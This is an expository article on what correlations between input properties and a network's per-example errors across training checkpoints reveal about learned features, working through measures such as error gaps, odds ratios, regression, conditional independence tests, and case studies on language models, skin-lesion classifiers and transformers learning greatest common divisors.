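# What correlations between input properties and errors during training reveal about learned features

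## Errors, input properties and checkpoints

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. A training procedure sets these numbers by showing the network batches of examples and, after each batch, adjusting the parameters to make its answers slightly less wrong. The designers know the procedure, but they have to find out afterwards what the network learned. One way that takes little effort is to save copies of the network during training, test every copy on the same inputs, and check whether the inputs each copy gets wrong share a measurable property, such as rare words or cluttered backgrounds. Such associations often grow early in training and later fade. Researchers disagree about whether that rise and fall shows which information the network uses.

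### Loss, surprisal and saved copies

Training works by pushing down the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. For a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, and for a language model, which predicts the next word of a text, the usual loss depends on the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A language model's loss on a single word has its own name, surprisal. *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (2019) defines it as

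$$S(x_i) = -\log_2 p(x_i \mid h_{i-1}),$$

where $x_i$ is the word that actually came next and $h_{i-1}$ is the model's internal state just before it. If the model gave that word a probability of one half, the surprisal is 1 bit; at one eighth it is 3 bits, and at certainty it is zero.

The average surprisal over a long text is the model's loss on that text, and AI companies treat it as a basic measure of progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (November 2026) published OpenAI's record of it as perplexity, an equivalent measure. Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and called loss "an excellent research tool" for uses such as forecasting how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. But an average doesn't show which words a model predicts poorly. It can also fall smoothly while particular abilities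 appear abruptly, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of research on the internal workings of networks. Researchers are therefore interested in per-example error, which is whether, or by how much, a model is wrong on one input. The simplest version for a classifier is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, while the usual measure for a language model is surprisal.

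A checkpoint is a copy of a model's parameters saved during training. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, describe a training run as a series of checkpoints, the last of which is the finished model. Anyone who has also saved the internal state of the training procedure can restart the run from any checkpoint. Outside researchers can do this work largely because developers have released checkpoints for several families of language models. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses those from OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia, in sizes up to 13 billion parameters. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) tracked the surprisal of a million examples throughout the training of each model it studied. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and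 Scale*, ran one set of test words through more than 1,400 checkpoints.

Training also involves chance, typically in the starting values of the parameters and the order of the examples. A single number, the seed, sets these random choices, so runs with different seeds are repeated trials of the same experiment. The choices can strongly affect the result on any one input. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 60,000 runs of the same training procedure, in which 36.2% of the resulting networks classified a certain test image correctly. These effects largely average out over many inputs, and Michaelov and colleagues found that the correlations they tracked followed almost the same course across seeds.

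### Dark images and light ones

An input property is a quantity that researchers can compute for each input without using the network, such as the frequency of a word or the average brightness of a photograph. Suppose they test a classifier on 500 dark and 500 light photographs, and at one checkpoint it misclassifies 200 of the dark ones (40%) and 100 of the light ones (20%). An error correlation expresses this kind of association as one number, for one property at one checkpoint. A correlation trajectory is the series of these numbers across checkpoints.

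*ImageNet-X* (2022) asked people to compare photographs with typical examples of the same category and mark how they differed, including whether they were darker or brighter. It then divided the error rate for each group by the overall error rate, so an error rate of 40% on dark images and 30% overall would give a ratio of about 1.33. In language models, the best-studied property is word frequency. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) tracked it in Pythia-70M, a small model from 2023, where the correlation between a word's rarity and its surprisal starts out weak and peaks at 0.95 after 128 training steps. Michaelov and colleagues found that the link with frequency weakened again as training continued, and more so in larger models.

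At the next checkpoint, after a little more training, the classifier misclassifies 110 of the 500 dark images (22%) and 90 of the 500 light ones (18%). The gap has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 4, which raises the question of what has changed in the network.

The error counts at the two checkpoints fit several explanations for the smaller gap between dark photographs and the rest. The network may have stopped treating darkness as evidence for some category. It may also rely on darkness as much as ever, but now classify most dark images correctly because it has learned something else, such as the outline of the object. Another possibility is that brightness never mattered and most of the dark photographs happened to show owls, which the network got better at recognizing. The owls would then be a confounder, a third factor that produces an association between two others. The gap also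 shrinks as both error rates approach zero, because they cannot then stay 20 points apart.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

Part of the difficulty is that a remark like "the network has a problem with dark images" can stand for any of four claims:

1. The network's errors vary with brightness.
2. The network represents brightness.
3. The network relies on brightness.
4. The network would fail without information about brightness.

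Counting is enough to show that a network makes more errors on photographs with a given property. But the count covers only the photographs and the answers, so a property that predicts errors well may correspond to nothing inside the network. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues look for rules such as "this detector misses more traffic lights in rain and low light". They take the visual attributes for these rules from a separate network and treat them as facts about the data, which the network under inspection may or may not represent.

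To show that a network represents brightness, researchers have to look at its internal activity. The standard method is to train a small separate classifier, called a probe, to predict brightness from that activity. If the probe succeeds, brightness is decodable. A flexible probe may recover information that a simple one cannot, so *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) defines decodability relative to a family of permitted probes and a tolerance for error. A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information. Barez and colleagues note that the information may be left over from earlier processing and not used by any later step.

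In the broad sense, a "feature" is information about the input that a network computes internally and may or may not use. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires a feature to be causally relevant to behaviour. The broad sense is more useful when the question is whether the network uses the information, because it allows a network to have a brightness feature that never affects its output.

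Reliance is causal, in that a network relies on a feature if changing that feature, with the rest held fixed, would change its output. In causal notation, $P(\hat{y} \mid do(b))$ is the probability that the network gives the answer $\hat{y}$ when somebody sets a photograph's brightness to $b$, rather than selecting photographs that already have that brightness. If that probability is the same for every $b$, the network does not use brightness, as *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* defines use. The paper proves that a property can be decodable from a network that does not use it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found examples in vision models that count objects, where a probe could read the count from activity that no longer affected the answer. It also found activity that affected the answer even though probes recovered little of the count from it.

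A network's errors can also be uncorrelated with a property it relies on, or correlated with one it ignores. Suppose that the 1,000 photographs all show owls or pigeons, and that 450 of the 500 dark ones are owls and 450 of the 500 light ones are pigeons. A network that labels every dark photograph "owl" and every light one "pigeon" will misclassify 50 in each group. Its error rate is 10% in both groups, so its errors are uncorrelated with brightness, although it uses only brightness to classify them. Now suppose that a different network first rescales every photograph to the same average brightness. Brightening a picture cannot change this network's answer, but the network may still err twice as often on the dark photographs, because cameras record less detail in poor light.

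The remaining claim, that the network would fail without the information, is stronger than the claim that it relies on it. A network might use both brightness and outline, so that darkening a pigeon sometimes changes the answer to "owl", yet still perform well using outline alone once brightness is removed. Barez and colleagues therefore warn that unchanged performance after a removal does not prove that the network was not using what researchers removed. The network may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the answer in another way. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a related complication in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. When researchers disable one component, later components can partly compensate, so the measured effect reflects the response of the whole system as well as the loss of that component.

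Using four claims is only a convenience. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes six levels for features alone, from mere statistical presence to an account that correctly predicts the results of changes it was not fitted to.

Evidence for the two causal claims normally comes from an intervention, a deliberate change to the input, the network or the training data to see what effect it has. For the dark images, a researcher could brighten the photographs, erase the brightness information from the network's internal activity, or retrain the network on a collection in which owls appear by day as often as by night. Nadkarni and colleagues do the equivalent of retraining for language models. They go back to a checkpoint, edit the documents that came next, rerun that stretch of training and compare the result with the original. Under their definition, the documents count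 as a cause even if there were other causes, and even if editing them lowers accuracy without making it collapse. Such a result supports a claim of reliance but falls well short of showing that the model would fail.

### Why anyone looks at errors

Error correlations fall far short of the causal claims, but they are still worth studying, mainly because the data are easier to collect. Testing behaviour requires only running the model and comparing its outputs with reference answers, which Barez and colleagues judge to be fast, cheap and easy to scale. Analysing a network's internals is slow and gets harder as models grow. Most current methods for tracing a computation through a language model explain the choice of one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They also need access to the model's internal activity, which outsiders often lack. Almost any developer who saves checkpoints and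 is willing to run a test can produce a list of right and wrong answers for each checkpoint.

It may also be possible to catch a shortcut while the network is learning it. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which gave the idea its standard formulation, describes decision rules that do well on ordinary benchmarks and fail under harder conditions. For example, darkness would be a shortcut to the label "owl" if the training photographs showed owls mostly at night. A good final score does not rule this out, because a network that uses the shortcut and one that recognises owls can score the same on similar photographs. The course of training may offer a clue that the final score does not. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*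 (2026), networks learning to classify coloured handwritten digits pick up the colour, a shortcut, almost at once and come to depend mainly on the digit's shape only later.

In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Saphra made the general case for examining several checkpoints, not just the last. Some of what researchers find in a finished network may be vestigial, she argued, like the human tailbone, and have been useful only at an earlier stage. She did not think observation alone would be enough, writing that "Causal claims require interventions!"

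### Three views, three disagreements

Three views of error correlations differ in what they emphasise. The first holds that errors show the network's rule, because at each stage of training the network follows a fairly simple rule and errs on the inputs where that rule gives the wrong answer. The second holds that errors reflect the data, because mistakes collect on rarer, noisier or more ambiguous inputs whichever features the network uses. The third holds that only intervention shows which features a network relies on, because networks that work quite differently can make the same mistakes.

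All three can accept the same counts of dark and light images, so the counts cannot decide between them. They part on three questions:

- What does a fading correlation mean? If errors show the rule, the shrinking gap suggests that the network has given up on brightness. If they reflect the data, the network has caught up on the harder photographs. Someone who trusts only interventions would want to see the photographs brightened at both checkpoints before saying either.
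- Do early correlations predict what the finished model relies on? A rule that the network adopts early might persist underneath later ones, or it might vanish without trace.
- How much of a correlation's rise and fall does measurement produce by itself, through the choice of score, test inputs and checkpoints?

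## How the link between a property and errors is measured

Researchers can calculate an error correlation from a list of right and wrong answers in several ways, none of which involves an intervention. The methods differ mainly in what they control for. The simplest compare two groups of inputs and control for nothing. More complex methods adjust for other properties of the input or compare only inputs with the same true label.

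### Two groups of photographs

At the first of the two checkpoints described above, the classifier misclassified 200 of 500 dark photographs and 100 of 500 light ones. The error gap is the difference between the two error rates:

$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{dark}) - P(\text{error} \mid \text{light}) = 0.40 - 0.20 = 0.20.$$

The gap of 20 percentage points has a direct practical meaning, namely 20 extra mistakes for every hundred dark photographs.

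The phi coefficient puts the same comparison on a scale from −1 to 1. It is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between two yes-or-no variables, so researchers can set it beside correlations for other properties. Let $a$ and $b$ be the numbers of wrong and right answers on dark photographs, and $c$ and $d$ the same numbers for light ones. Then

$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}} = \frac{200 \cdot 400 - 300 \cdot 100}{\sqrt{500 \cdot 500 \cdot 300 \cdot 700}} \approx 0.22.$$

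The odds ratio compares odds instead of rates. The odds of an error are 200 to 300 on dark photographs and 100 to 400 on light ones, which gives

$$\text{OR} = \frac{a/b}{c/d} = \frac{200/300}{100/400} \approx 2.7.$$

An odds ratio of 1 means there is no link between the property and errors. Its main advantage is that logistic regression, described below, can estimate it while adjusting for other properties.

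By the next checkpoint, with 110 and 90 errors, the gap is smaller, and phi has fallen to 0.05 and the odds ratio to about 1.3. But the three measures don't always move in the same direction. If a later checkpoint misclassified 20 dark photographs and 8 light ones, the gap would fall to 2.4 points, while phi would rise to 0.07 and the odds ratio would return to 2.6.

### Ranks and losses

Sorting photographs into dark and light throws information away, because brightness varies continuously. Counting right and wrong answers does too. A network whose probability for the right answer drops from 0.9 to 0.6 has got worse at that photograph without making an error. Spearman's rank correlation uses the full range of both quantities. The researcher ranks the inputs by the property, ranks them again by loss, and checks how well the rankings agree. For $n$ inputs without ties, where $d_i$ is the difference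 between the two ranks of input $i$,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}.$$

Suppose four photographs, from darkest to brightest, have losses of 3.0, 3.5, 0.4 and 0.2. Their loss ranks are 3, 4, 2 and 1, and the squared differences from their brightness ranks of 1, 2, 3 and 4 add up to 18. This gives a $\rho$ of −0.8, so brighter photographs tend to have lower losses. Changing the loss of 3.5 to 35 would not change $\rho$, so $\rho$ is a good choice when a few inputs have enormous losses, which could dominate a Pearson correlation.

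### Adjusting for owls

All these measures can show a link between a property and errors that is due to another property. Suppose 300 of the 500 dark photographs and 100 of the 500 light ones show owls, and the rest show pigeons. Suppose also that the classifier misclassifies 60% of owls and 10% of pigeons, whatever the light. It then makes 180 + 20 = 200 errors on the dark photographs and 60 + 40 = 100 on the light ones. These are the same counts as at the first checkpoint, even though brightness doesn't affect the error rate within either species.

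Logistic regression can separate the two properties. At each checkpoint $t$, the researcher fits

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{error}) = \log \frac{P(\text{error})}{1 - P(\text{error})} = a_t + \sum_j b_{jt} z_j,$$

where $z_j$ is the value of property $j$ for a given input. The coefficient $b_{jt}$ is the change in the log odds of an error when property $j$ goes up by one unit and the other properties in the equation stay the same, so $e^{b_{jt}}$ is an adjusted odds ratio. With darkness as the only property (1 for dark, 0 for light), its coefficient is log 2.67, or 0.98. Once the equation also contains a variable for owls, the coefficient for darkness drops to zero and the one for owls is 2.6, an odds ratio of 13.5. Fitting the equation again at every checkpoint produces a series of coefficients for each property, an adjusted trajectory.

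Michaelov and colleagues computed trajectories of this kind for language models. They used linear regression because the variable they predicted, a word's log-probability, is continuous. The predictors were the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability (its probability given the four words before it) and its similarity in meaning to the context. They rescaled all the variables to the same spread so that the three coefficients would be comparable.

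Another measure is $R^2$, the share of the variation that a regression explains. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025) uses the frequencies of the subject and the verb to predict how strongly models prefer grammatical sentences, and takes a low $R^2$ as a sign that frequency has less influence on the preference. But a low $R^2$ can also mean that the preferences are noisier.

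Regression can adjust only for properties that researchers have measured. It also has trouble separating the contributions of correlated properties. In *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026), the coefficient for frequency changed sign in a regression that also included predictability, which the paper attributes to the correlation between the two.

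### The same inputs at every checkpoint

Testing 1,000 photographs at ten checkpoints yields 10,000 results, but far fewer than 10,000 independent pieces of evidence. A network that misclassifies a photograph at one checkpoint will often misclassify it at the next. If each of $n$ inputs contributes $m$ results, and results for the same input have an average correlation of $r$, the effective number of observations for a property that stays constant is roughly

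$$\frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)r}.$$

With $r = 0.8$, the 10,000 results carry about as much information as 1,220 independent ones. Pooling them as if they were independent would make the reported margins of error nearly three times too narrow.

The usual remedy is to cluster the standard errors by input, which allows for the possibility that results for the same input vary together. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) does this for finished language models, because the same source programs recur across its tests. In one of its regressions, the odds of an error rose by a factor of 1.05 with each doubling in the length of a program's execution trace. The 95% interval, 0.99 to 1.11, includes 1, so the data are compatible with no link.

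*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) also clusters by test item, and gives each item its own term in the regression. This suits its purpose of finding how features of a model's written reasoning differ between right and wrong answers. But if the feature were a fixed input property, such as the brightness of a photograph, the photograph's own term would absorb its effect, along with the effect of everything else about the picture that stays the same across checkpoints. The regression could still show how the effect of brightness changes between checkpoints, but not how large it is at any one of them.

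The dependence helps when comparing two checkpoints. Both tests use the same photographs, so quirks of the sample partly cancel out, and treating the tests as separate samples would usually overstate the uncertainty about the change. A simple way to estimate this uncertainty is to draw photographs at random with replacement, recompute both correlations from the same draw, and repeat this many times to see how much the difference varies. This measures only the uncertainty from the choice of photographs. To find out how much a trajectory depends on chance in training, researchers need runs with different seeds.

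### Summarising the learning curve first

Researchers can also reverse the order of the analysis by first reducing each example's learning curve (its loss at every checkpoint) to a single number, such as its learning time, and then regressing that number on the example's properties. This leaves one observation per example, so the dependence between checkpoints no longer matters.

In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen applied this method to five training runs of a small language model with 124 million parameters. They published the final version in 2024. Each run had its own seed and its own ordering of 5.1 billion tokens of English web text. The team saved 222 checkpoints per run, at intervals that grew from 100 steps at the start to 25,000 at the end, and recorded the surprisal of a million tokens that the models had not trained on.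 They then computed these summaries for every token:

- Final surprisal is the average surprisal over the last quarter of training.
- Learning time, which they call age of acquisition, comes from a smooth curve fitted to the surprisals. It is the point, on a logarithmic scale of steps, at which the curve first gets halfway from chance level to its own minimum. With 50,000 possible tokens, chance is about 15.6 bits, so a token whose curve bottoms out at 3.6 bits counts as learned when the curve first reaches 9.6.
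- Forgetting is the sum of all the rises along the same curve.
- Variability is the standard deviation of surprisal over the last quarter of training.

For a given example, these numbers are mostly stable across training runs. The correlation between runs was 0.98 for final surprisal, 0.84 for learning time, 0.79 for forgetting and 0.65 for variability. Even sudden jumps in a single token's surprisal tended to recur at similar points in runs that saw the data in a different order.

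Chang and colleagues then predicted each summary from six properties, adding one at a time. With a million examples, every property passed a significance test, so they reported how much each one added to the variation explained:

| | Final surprisal | Learning time | Forgetting | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency alone | 26.8% | 76.3% | 8.3% | 24.8% |
| Added by 5-gram probability | 32.5% | 0.1% | 14.9% | 5.0% |
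| Added by context length | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| All six properties | 61.2% | 78.1% | 27.2% | 31.5% |

A token's frequency nearly determines when a model learns it, but only weakly predicts whether the model will later forget it. The models learned frequent tokens earlier, predicted them better in the end, and were more stable on them. Tokens that were more likely given the previous four also had lower final surprisal, forgetting and variability. This likelihood has a correlation of 0.63 with frequency, and the procedure attributes whatever the two share to frequency because it was entered first. Longer contexts were associated with slightly better final predictions, but also with slightly later learning, more forgetting and more variability.

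Summarizing a learning curve as a single learning time can mislead. Tokens with a low 5-gram probability appeared to have marginally *earlier* learning times. Chang and colleagues looked at the 122 examples that were among both the least probable 1% and the earliest-learned 1%, and found that the models had never really learned these tokens. In 96% of the examples, surprisal never improved on chance by more than 5%. The curves dipped slightly during the first thousand steps and then mostly rose, so they got halfway to their minimum early because the minimum was barely below chance.

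Chang and colleagues also note that a model may reach the same surprisal at two points in training by different internal strategies, such as relying on frequency at first and on context later. The regressions relate properties of the text to the curves, so they cannot distinguish these strategies.

A learning-time regression also doesn't show when the correlation occurs during training. To find this, the same study correlated the models' surprisals with those of n-gram models at individual checkpoints. The match with plain word frequency was closest at around step 1,000, and the matches with 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models then peaked in that order. The models' generated text started similarly, with about 99.8% of tokens at step 100 being "the", a comma or a full stop. Michaelov and colleagues later found that such phases were consistent across architectures, training data and model sizes. Researchers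 can also compare a network's errors with those of a simple classifier or of other networks trained in the same way.

### Holding the true label fixed

The owls suggest a more targeted control for classifiers, which is to compare only inputs with the same true label. In 2020 Reimers, Runge and Denzler, in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, built a test on this idea. What they call a feature, $X$, is an input property such as darkness. The test asks whether the network's output $\hat{Y}$ still depends on $X$ once the true label $Y$ is known. If it does not, then

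$$P(\hat{y} \mid x, y) = P(\hat{y} \mid y)$$

for all values of $x$, and the two are conditionally independent given the label.

Statistical dependence between a feature and a network's output can be read as a sign that the network uses the feature. The argument starts from Reichenbach's common cause principle, which holds that if two quantities are dependent, then one causes the other or something else causes both. The network computes its output after the image exists, so the output cannot cause the feature. In the causal diagram that Reimers and colleagues draw, only the true label could cause both, so if the feature and output remain dependent when the label is fixed, the feature must influence the output.

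The researchers illustrated this with a tiny network that distinguished pictures of a box from pictures of a cross, with random noise in every pixel. Its design limited it to looking for one small pattern, which the researchers could identify from its parameters. Seven patterns occurred in boxes and never in crosses, and the presence of each explained at least 97.8% of the variation in the output. When the researchers held the label fixed, only the pattern the network used still had a significant link with the output.

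In a task with two classes, the true label and whether the network was right together determine its answer. Testing the answer against darkness within each class therefore amounts to computing the error gap separately for owls and pigeons. In the example where species explains everything, both gaps are zero, and the test correctly finds no link. The test also detects a link in the network that labels every dark photograph "owl", which the overall gap misses. That network has the same error rate on dark and light photographs overall, but it gets every dark owl right and every light owl wrong.

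### Melanomas and moles

In 2022, Penzel, Reimers and colleagues repeated the test throughout training in *Investigating Neural Network Training on a Feature Level using Conditional Independence*. They used three statistical tests of conditional independence, each with a significance threshold of 0.01, and counted a feature as used if at least two detected dependence. In one test, they shuffled feature values among images with the same label a thousand times and checked whether the real pairing of features and outputs showed a stronger link than nearly all the shuffled ones.

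Penzel and colleagues justified the majority vote with a theorem from Shah and Peters (2018), *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*. According to the theorem, a test that keeps its false-positive rate below a given level for every conditionally independent distribution can never detect dependence more often than that level. But the proof requires the variable held fixed to be continuous. Shah and Peters note that when this variable takes only two values, one can test within each group and combine the results. All three of Penzel and colleagues' tasks had two classes, so the theorem does not apply to them. The vote was still sensible, because the tests disagreed in practice. When a network learned to tell handwritten threes from eights, one of the three tests indicated that the network used nearly every feature throughout training.

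The clearest check came from an artificial task in which only two of 100 input numbers determined the class. The untrained network's output depended on about 26 of the 100. That number fell to three when the network had learned a roughly linear rule, and to the correct two after 45 rounds of training. Accuracy stayed flat for about 20 rounds in the middle of this period, while the network's decision boundary grew sharper.

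Penzel and colleagues also studied a harder, medical task, in which two networks learned to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles using more than 33,000 photographs. One network started from parameters trained on everyday images, and the other from random ones. They tested twelve features after every batch: four that dermatologists use, four known sources of bias, such as the patient's age and coloured patches stuck beside the mole, and four that should have been almost useless for the task.

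The pre-trained network used a quarter of the features at the start, and the network trained from scratch used none. Both levelled off at about 60% after some 200 batches. By the end, both used all four biases and relied heavily on the number of colours in the lesion. Among the other medical features, the pre-trained network relied more on an irregular border, and the other network relied more on structures visible under magnification. A second network trained from scratch gave very similar results. With twelve features and about a thousand batches, testing each feature on each batch at this threshold would produce around 120 false positives even if the networks used none of the features, so sustained results deserve more weight than isolated ones.

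Both networks also appeared to use the image's identification number, which is not in the picture. Images from the same source have consecutive numbers in the archive, so the number indicates the source, and photographs from different sources may differ in visible ways. Fixing the label rules out the label as a confounder, but not other features that vary with the tested one among images of the same class. Reimers and colleagues exclude these features in their diagram by assuming that all the remaining features are independent of the tested one, which is rarely true of real images.

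Difficulty can also produce a positive result. Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021) examined the number of distinct structures in a lesion in *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*, an earlier application to fully trained classifiers. A test sensitive to any kind of dependence was positive for 20 of 23 outputs, but a linear test was positive for only four. They concluded that having many structures probably makes a lesion harder to classify without favouring any diagnosis. The network that rescales every photograph to the same brightness would give a similar result if it erred more often on dark pictures of both species, because its answers would vary with darkness within each class even though it does not rely on brightness.

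A negative result is only weak evidence that a network ignores a feature, since the test may have had too little data to detect a small effect. Penzel and colleagues used random samples of only 1,000 images in two of their three tests. The original paper had concluded that a positive result means the feature causes the output. Penzel and colleagues were more cautious. In their view, the test detects information flowing from the feature to the prediction, but cannot show that changing the feature would change a particular prediction.

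In *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025), Penzel and Denzler, two of the same researchers, moved away from the test for such reasons. They object that it gives only a yes or no, and that questions about interventions cannot in general be answered from data on associations. Instead, they gradually edit a picture and measure how much the output changes. Darkening or lightening the fur of one dog significantly shifted the outputs of three networks trained to tell cats from dogs, but it changed the predicted species only in the two whose training pictures had linked fur colour to species.

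### Which question each measure answers

All the measures in this table describe associations, including those that control for something.

| Measure | What it controls for | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Error gap | Nothing | How many more mistakes per hundred inputs does the network make when the property is present? |
| Phi coefficient | Nothing | How strong is the link on a scale from −1 to 1? |
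| Odds ratio | Nothing | By what factor do the odds of an error differ between the groups? |
| Rank correlation with loss | Nothing | Does loss tend to rise or fall as the property increases? |
| Regression at each checkpoint | Other measured properties | Does the link remain among inputs that are otherwise alike, and how does it change during training? |
| Regression on learning-curve summaries | Other measured properties | Which properties predict when, how well and how stably the network learns an example? |
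| Conditional independence test | The true label | Does the output vary with the property among inputs of the same class? |

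## The case that errors show the rule a network is using

A child learning subtraction might write 58 − 37 = 21, 52 − 37 = 25 and 81 − 46 = 45. Only the first answer is right, but one rule gives all three: in each column, subtract the smaller digit from the larger. A teacher might notice that the mistakes come only in problems that require borrowing, which is an error correlation. If she can also predict the wrong answers, she has more or less found the rule.

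The view that errors show a network's rule relies on the same reasoning. It is most convincing when one property separates right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly and a single rule also predicts what the wrong answers will be. Small networks trained on arithmetic can come very close to meeting these conditions, while image classifiers meet them only partly.

### How much a simple classifier explains

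*SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) examined whether a network early in training behaves like a much simpler model. The main comparison was with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and picks one of two categories depending on whether the total passes a threshold. The comparison had to show how much of the network's success the linear classifier could account for. Accuracies alone could not show this, because two classifiers that are each right on 75% of images may be right on different ones.

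Their measure uses mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let $Y$ be the true label, $F$ the network's answer and $L$ the linear classifier's answer. Then

$$I(F;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid F),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees the network's answer, and $H(Y \mid F)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With equal numbers of owls and pigeons, $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. A network that is always right removes the whole bit, and one that guesses at random removes none of it.

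Someone who already knows the linear classifier's answer has less to learn from the network's. What the network still adds is $I(F;Y \mid L)$, the further drop in uncertainty. Subtracting this from the network's total leaves the part that the linear classifier had already supplied, which Nakkiran and colleagues call the performance correlation:

$$\mu_Y(F;L) = I(F;Y) - I(F;Y \mid L).$$

There is an equivalent form. The two answers together carry the same information about the label whichever one comes first, so

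$$I(L;Y) + I(F;Y \mid L) = I(F;Y) + I(L;Y \mid F),$$

and therefore

$$\mu_Y(F;L) = I(L;Y) - I(L;Y \mid F).$$

Suppose a linear classifier is right on 80% of owls and 80% of pigeons, so its answers carry 0.278 bits of information about the label. A network copies the classifier's answer on a random 90% of photographs and gives the opposite answer on the rest. The network is then right 74% of the time, and its answers carry 0.173 bits. All of this information comes from the linear classifier, so $\mu$ is also 0.173 and the explained share, $\mu / I(F;Y)$, is 1. Suppose a second network is also right 74% of the time, but its mistakes are unrelated to the linear classifier's. Its $\mu$ is 0.061, a share of about 35%. The second network and the linear classifier overlap this much because both carry information about the same labels.

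A high share therefore means little without a baseline. Nakkiran and colleagues used a random classifier that carried as much information about the label as the linear one but made its mistakes at random. They compared the two on four tasks with two categories each: handwritten digits (0 to 4 against 5 to 9), two ways of dividing the CIFAR-10 photographs, and an artificial problem. They measured the shares when the network first matched the linear classifier's performance. Across all four tasks, the linear classifier explained between 0.74 and 0.80 of the network's performance. On one CIFAR task, it explained 0.80 and the random one 0.31. The comparison was least decisive for the digits, where the random classifier explained 0.52.

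After this point the networks kept improving, but $\mu$ levelled off near $I(L;Y)$ and did not shrink, even when training continued until the networks fitted every training image. The team found a similar pattern when they compared an 18-layer network with small networks of two, four and six layers. Each small network explained about 0.7 of the large one's performance at the corresponding stage, compared with 0.20 to 0.40 for random classifiers. They concluded that training first finds a simple classifier, then keeps it while adding more complex parts.

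The levelling off is weaker evidence than the early match. By the second form of the definition, $\mu$ falls below $I(L;Y)$ only if the linear classifier has information about the label that the network's answer lacks. If a network is always right, its answer already determines the label, so $\mu$ equals $I(L;Y)$ for *every* possible $L$, including classifiers the network has never resembled. The levelling off does show that the networks did not start failing on images that the linear classifier got right, but they may have come to classify those images in a different way.

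Nakkiran and colleagues claimed only that some linear classifier closely matches the network's answers early in training, not that the network itself is linear. In one small demonstration, the network's boundary between the two categories was far from straight outside the region that contained the data. Later work has also narrowed the finding. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) attributes networks' bias toward simple functions to particular design choices, above all the activation function, which transforms each unit's total before passing it on. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes research in which this bias was so strong in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, that researchers could construct noisy data sets from which the transformers failed to learn.

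These experiments are a limited test of the view. They leave about a fifth of the early performance unexplained, and because there are only two categories, knowing that an answer is wrong is enough to know which answer the network gave. Arithmetic problems can have thousands or millions of possible answers, so predicting the specific wrong answers is a much harder test of a proposed rule.

### Greatest common divisors

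Charton (2023), in *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, trained small transformers to find the largest whole number that divides two others. For 8 and 12 it is 4. The networks saw only pairs of numbers up to a million together with the right answer, all written as strings of digits. Charton varied the number base in which he wrote them, and the results depended heavily on it:

| Base | Random pairs answered correctly | Divisors from 1 to 100 answered correctly |
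|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6% | 7 |
| 10 | 84.7% | 13 |
| 30 | 94.7% | 27 |
| 31 | 61.3% | 2 |
| 420 | 96.8% | 38 |

The two columns differ so much because small divisors are far more common than large ones. A random pair has greatest common divisor $k$ with probability $6/(\pi^2 k^2)$, so 61% of pairs have a greatest common divisor of 1. A network that always answered 1 would score about as well as the base-31 network.

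Charton found that three rules covered almost every answer, right or wrong:

1. The network gives the same answer to practically all pairs with the same greatest common divisor.
2. The divisors it gets right are products of the primes that divide the base.
3. For any other divisor, it answers with the largest of its correct divisors that divides the true one.

In base 10, the network is correct when the true answer is 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16, or one of these multiplied by 5 or 25. When the true answer is 15, the network answers 5. When it is 36, the network answers 4, and when it is 7, the network answers 1. The rules also predict overall accuracy. Adding up $6/(\pi^2 k^2)$ for these fifteen correct answers gives 84.3%, and the network scored 84.7%.

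The base matters because it determines which divisors can be recognized from a number's last digits. In base 10, the last digit determines whether 2 or 5 divides the number, and the last two digits determine whether 4 or 25 does. Divisibility by 3 or 7 depends on all the digits. In base 2, the network only has to count the zeros at the end of each number. For 8 and 12 (1000 and 1100 in binary), the smaller count is two, so the answer is 2², or 4. For 7 and 14 (111 and 1110), the smaller count is zero, so the network answers 2⁰, or 1, instead of 7.

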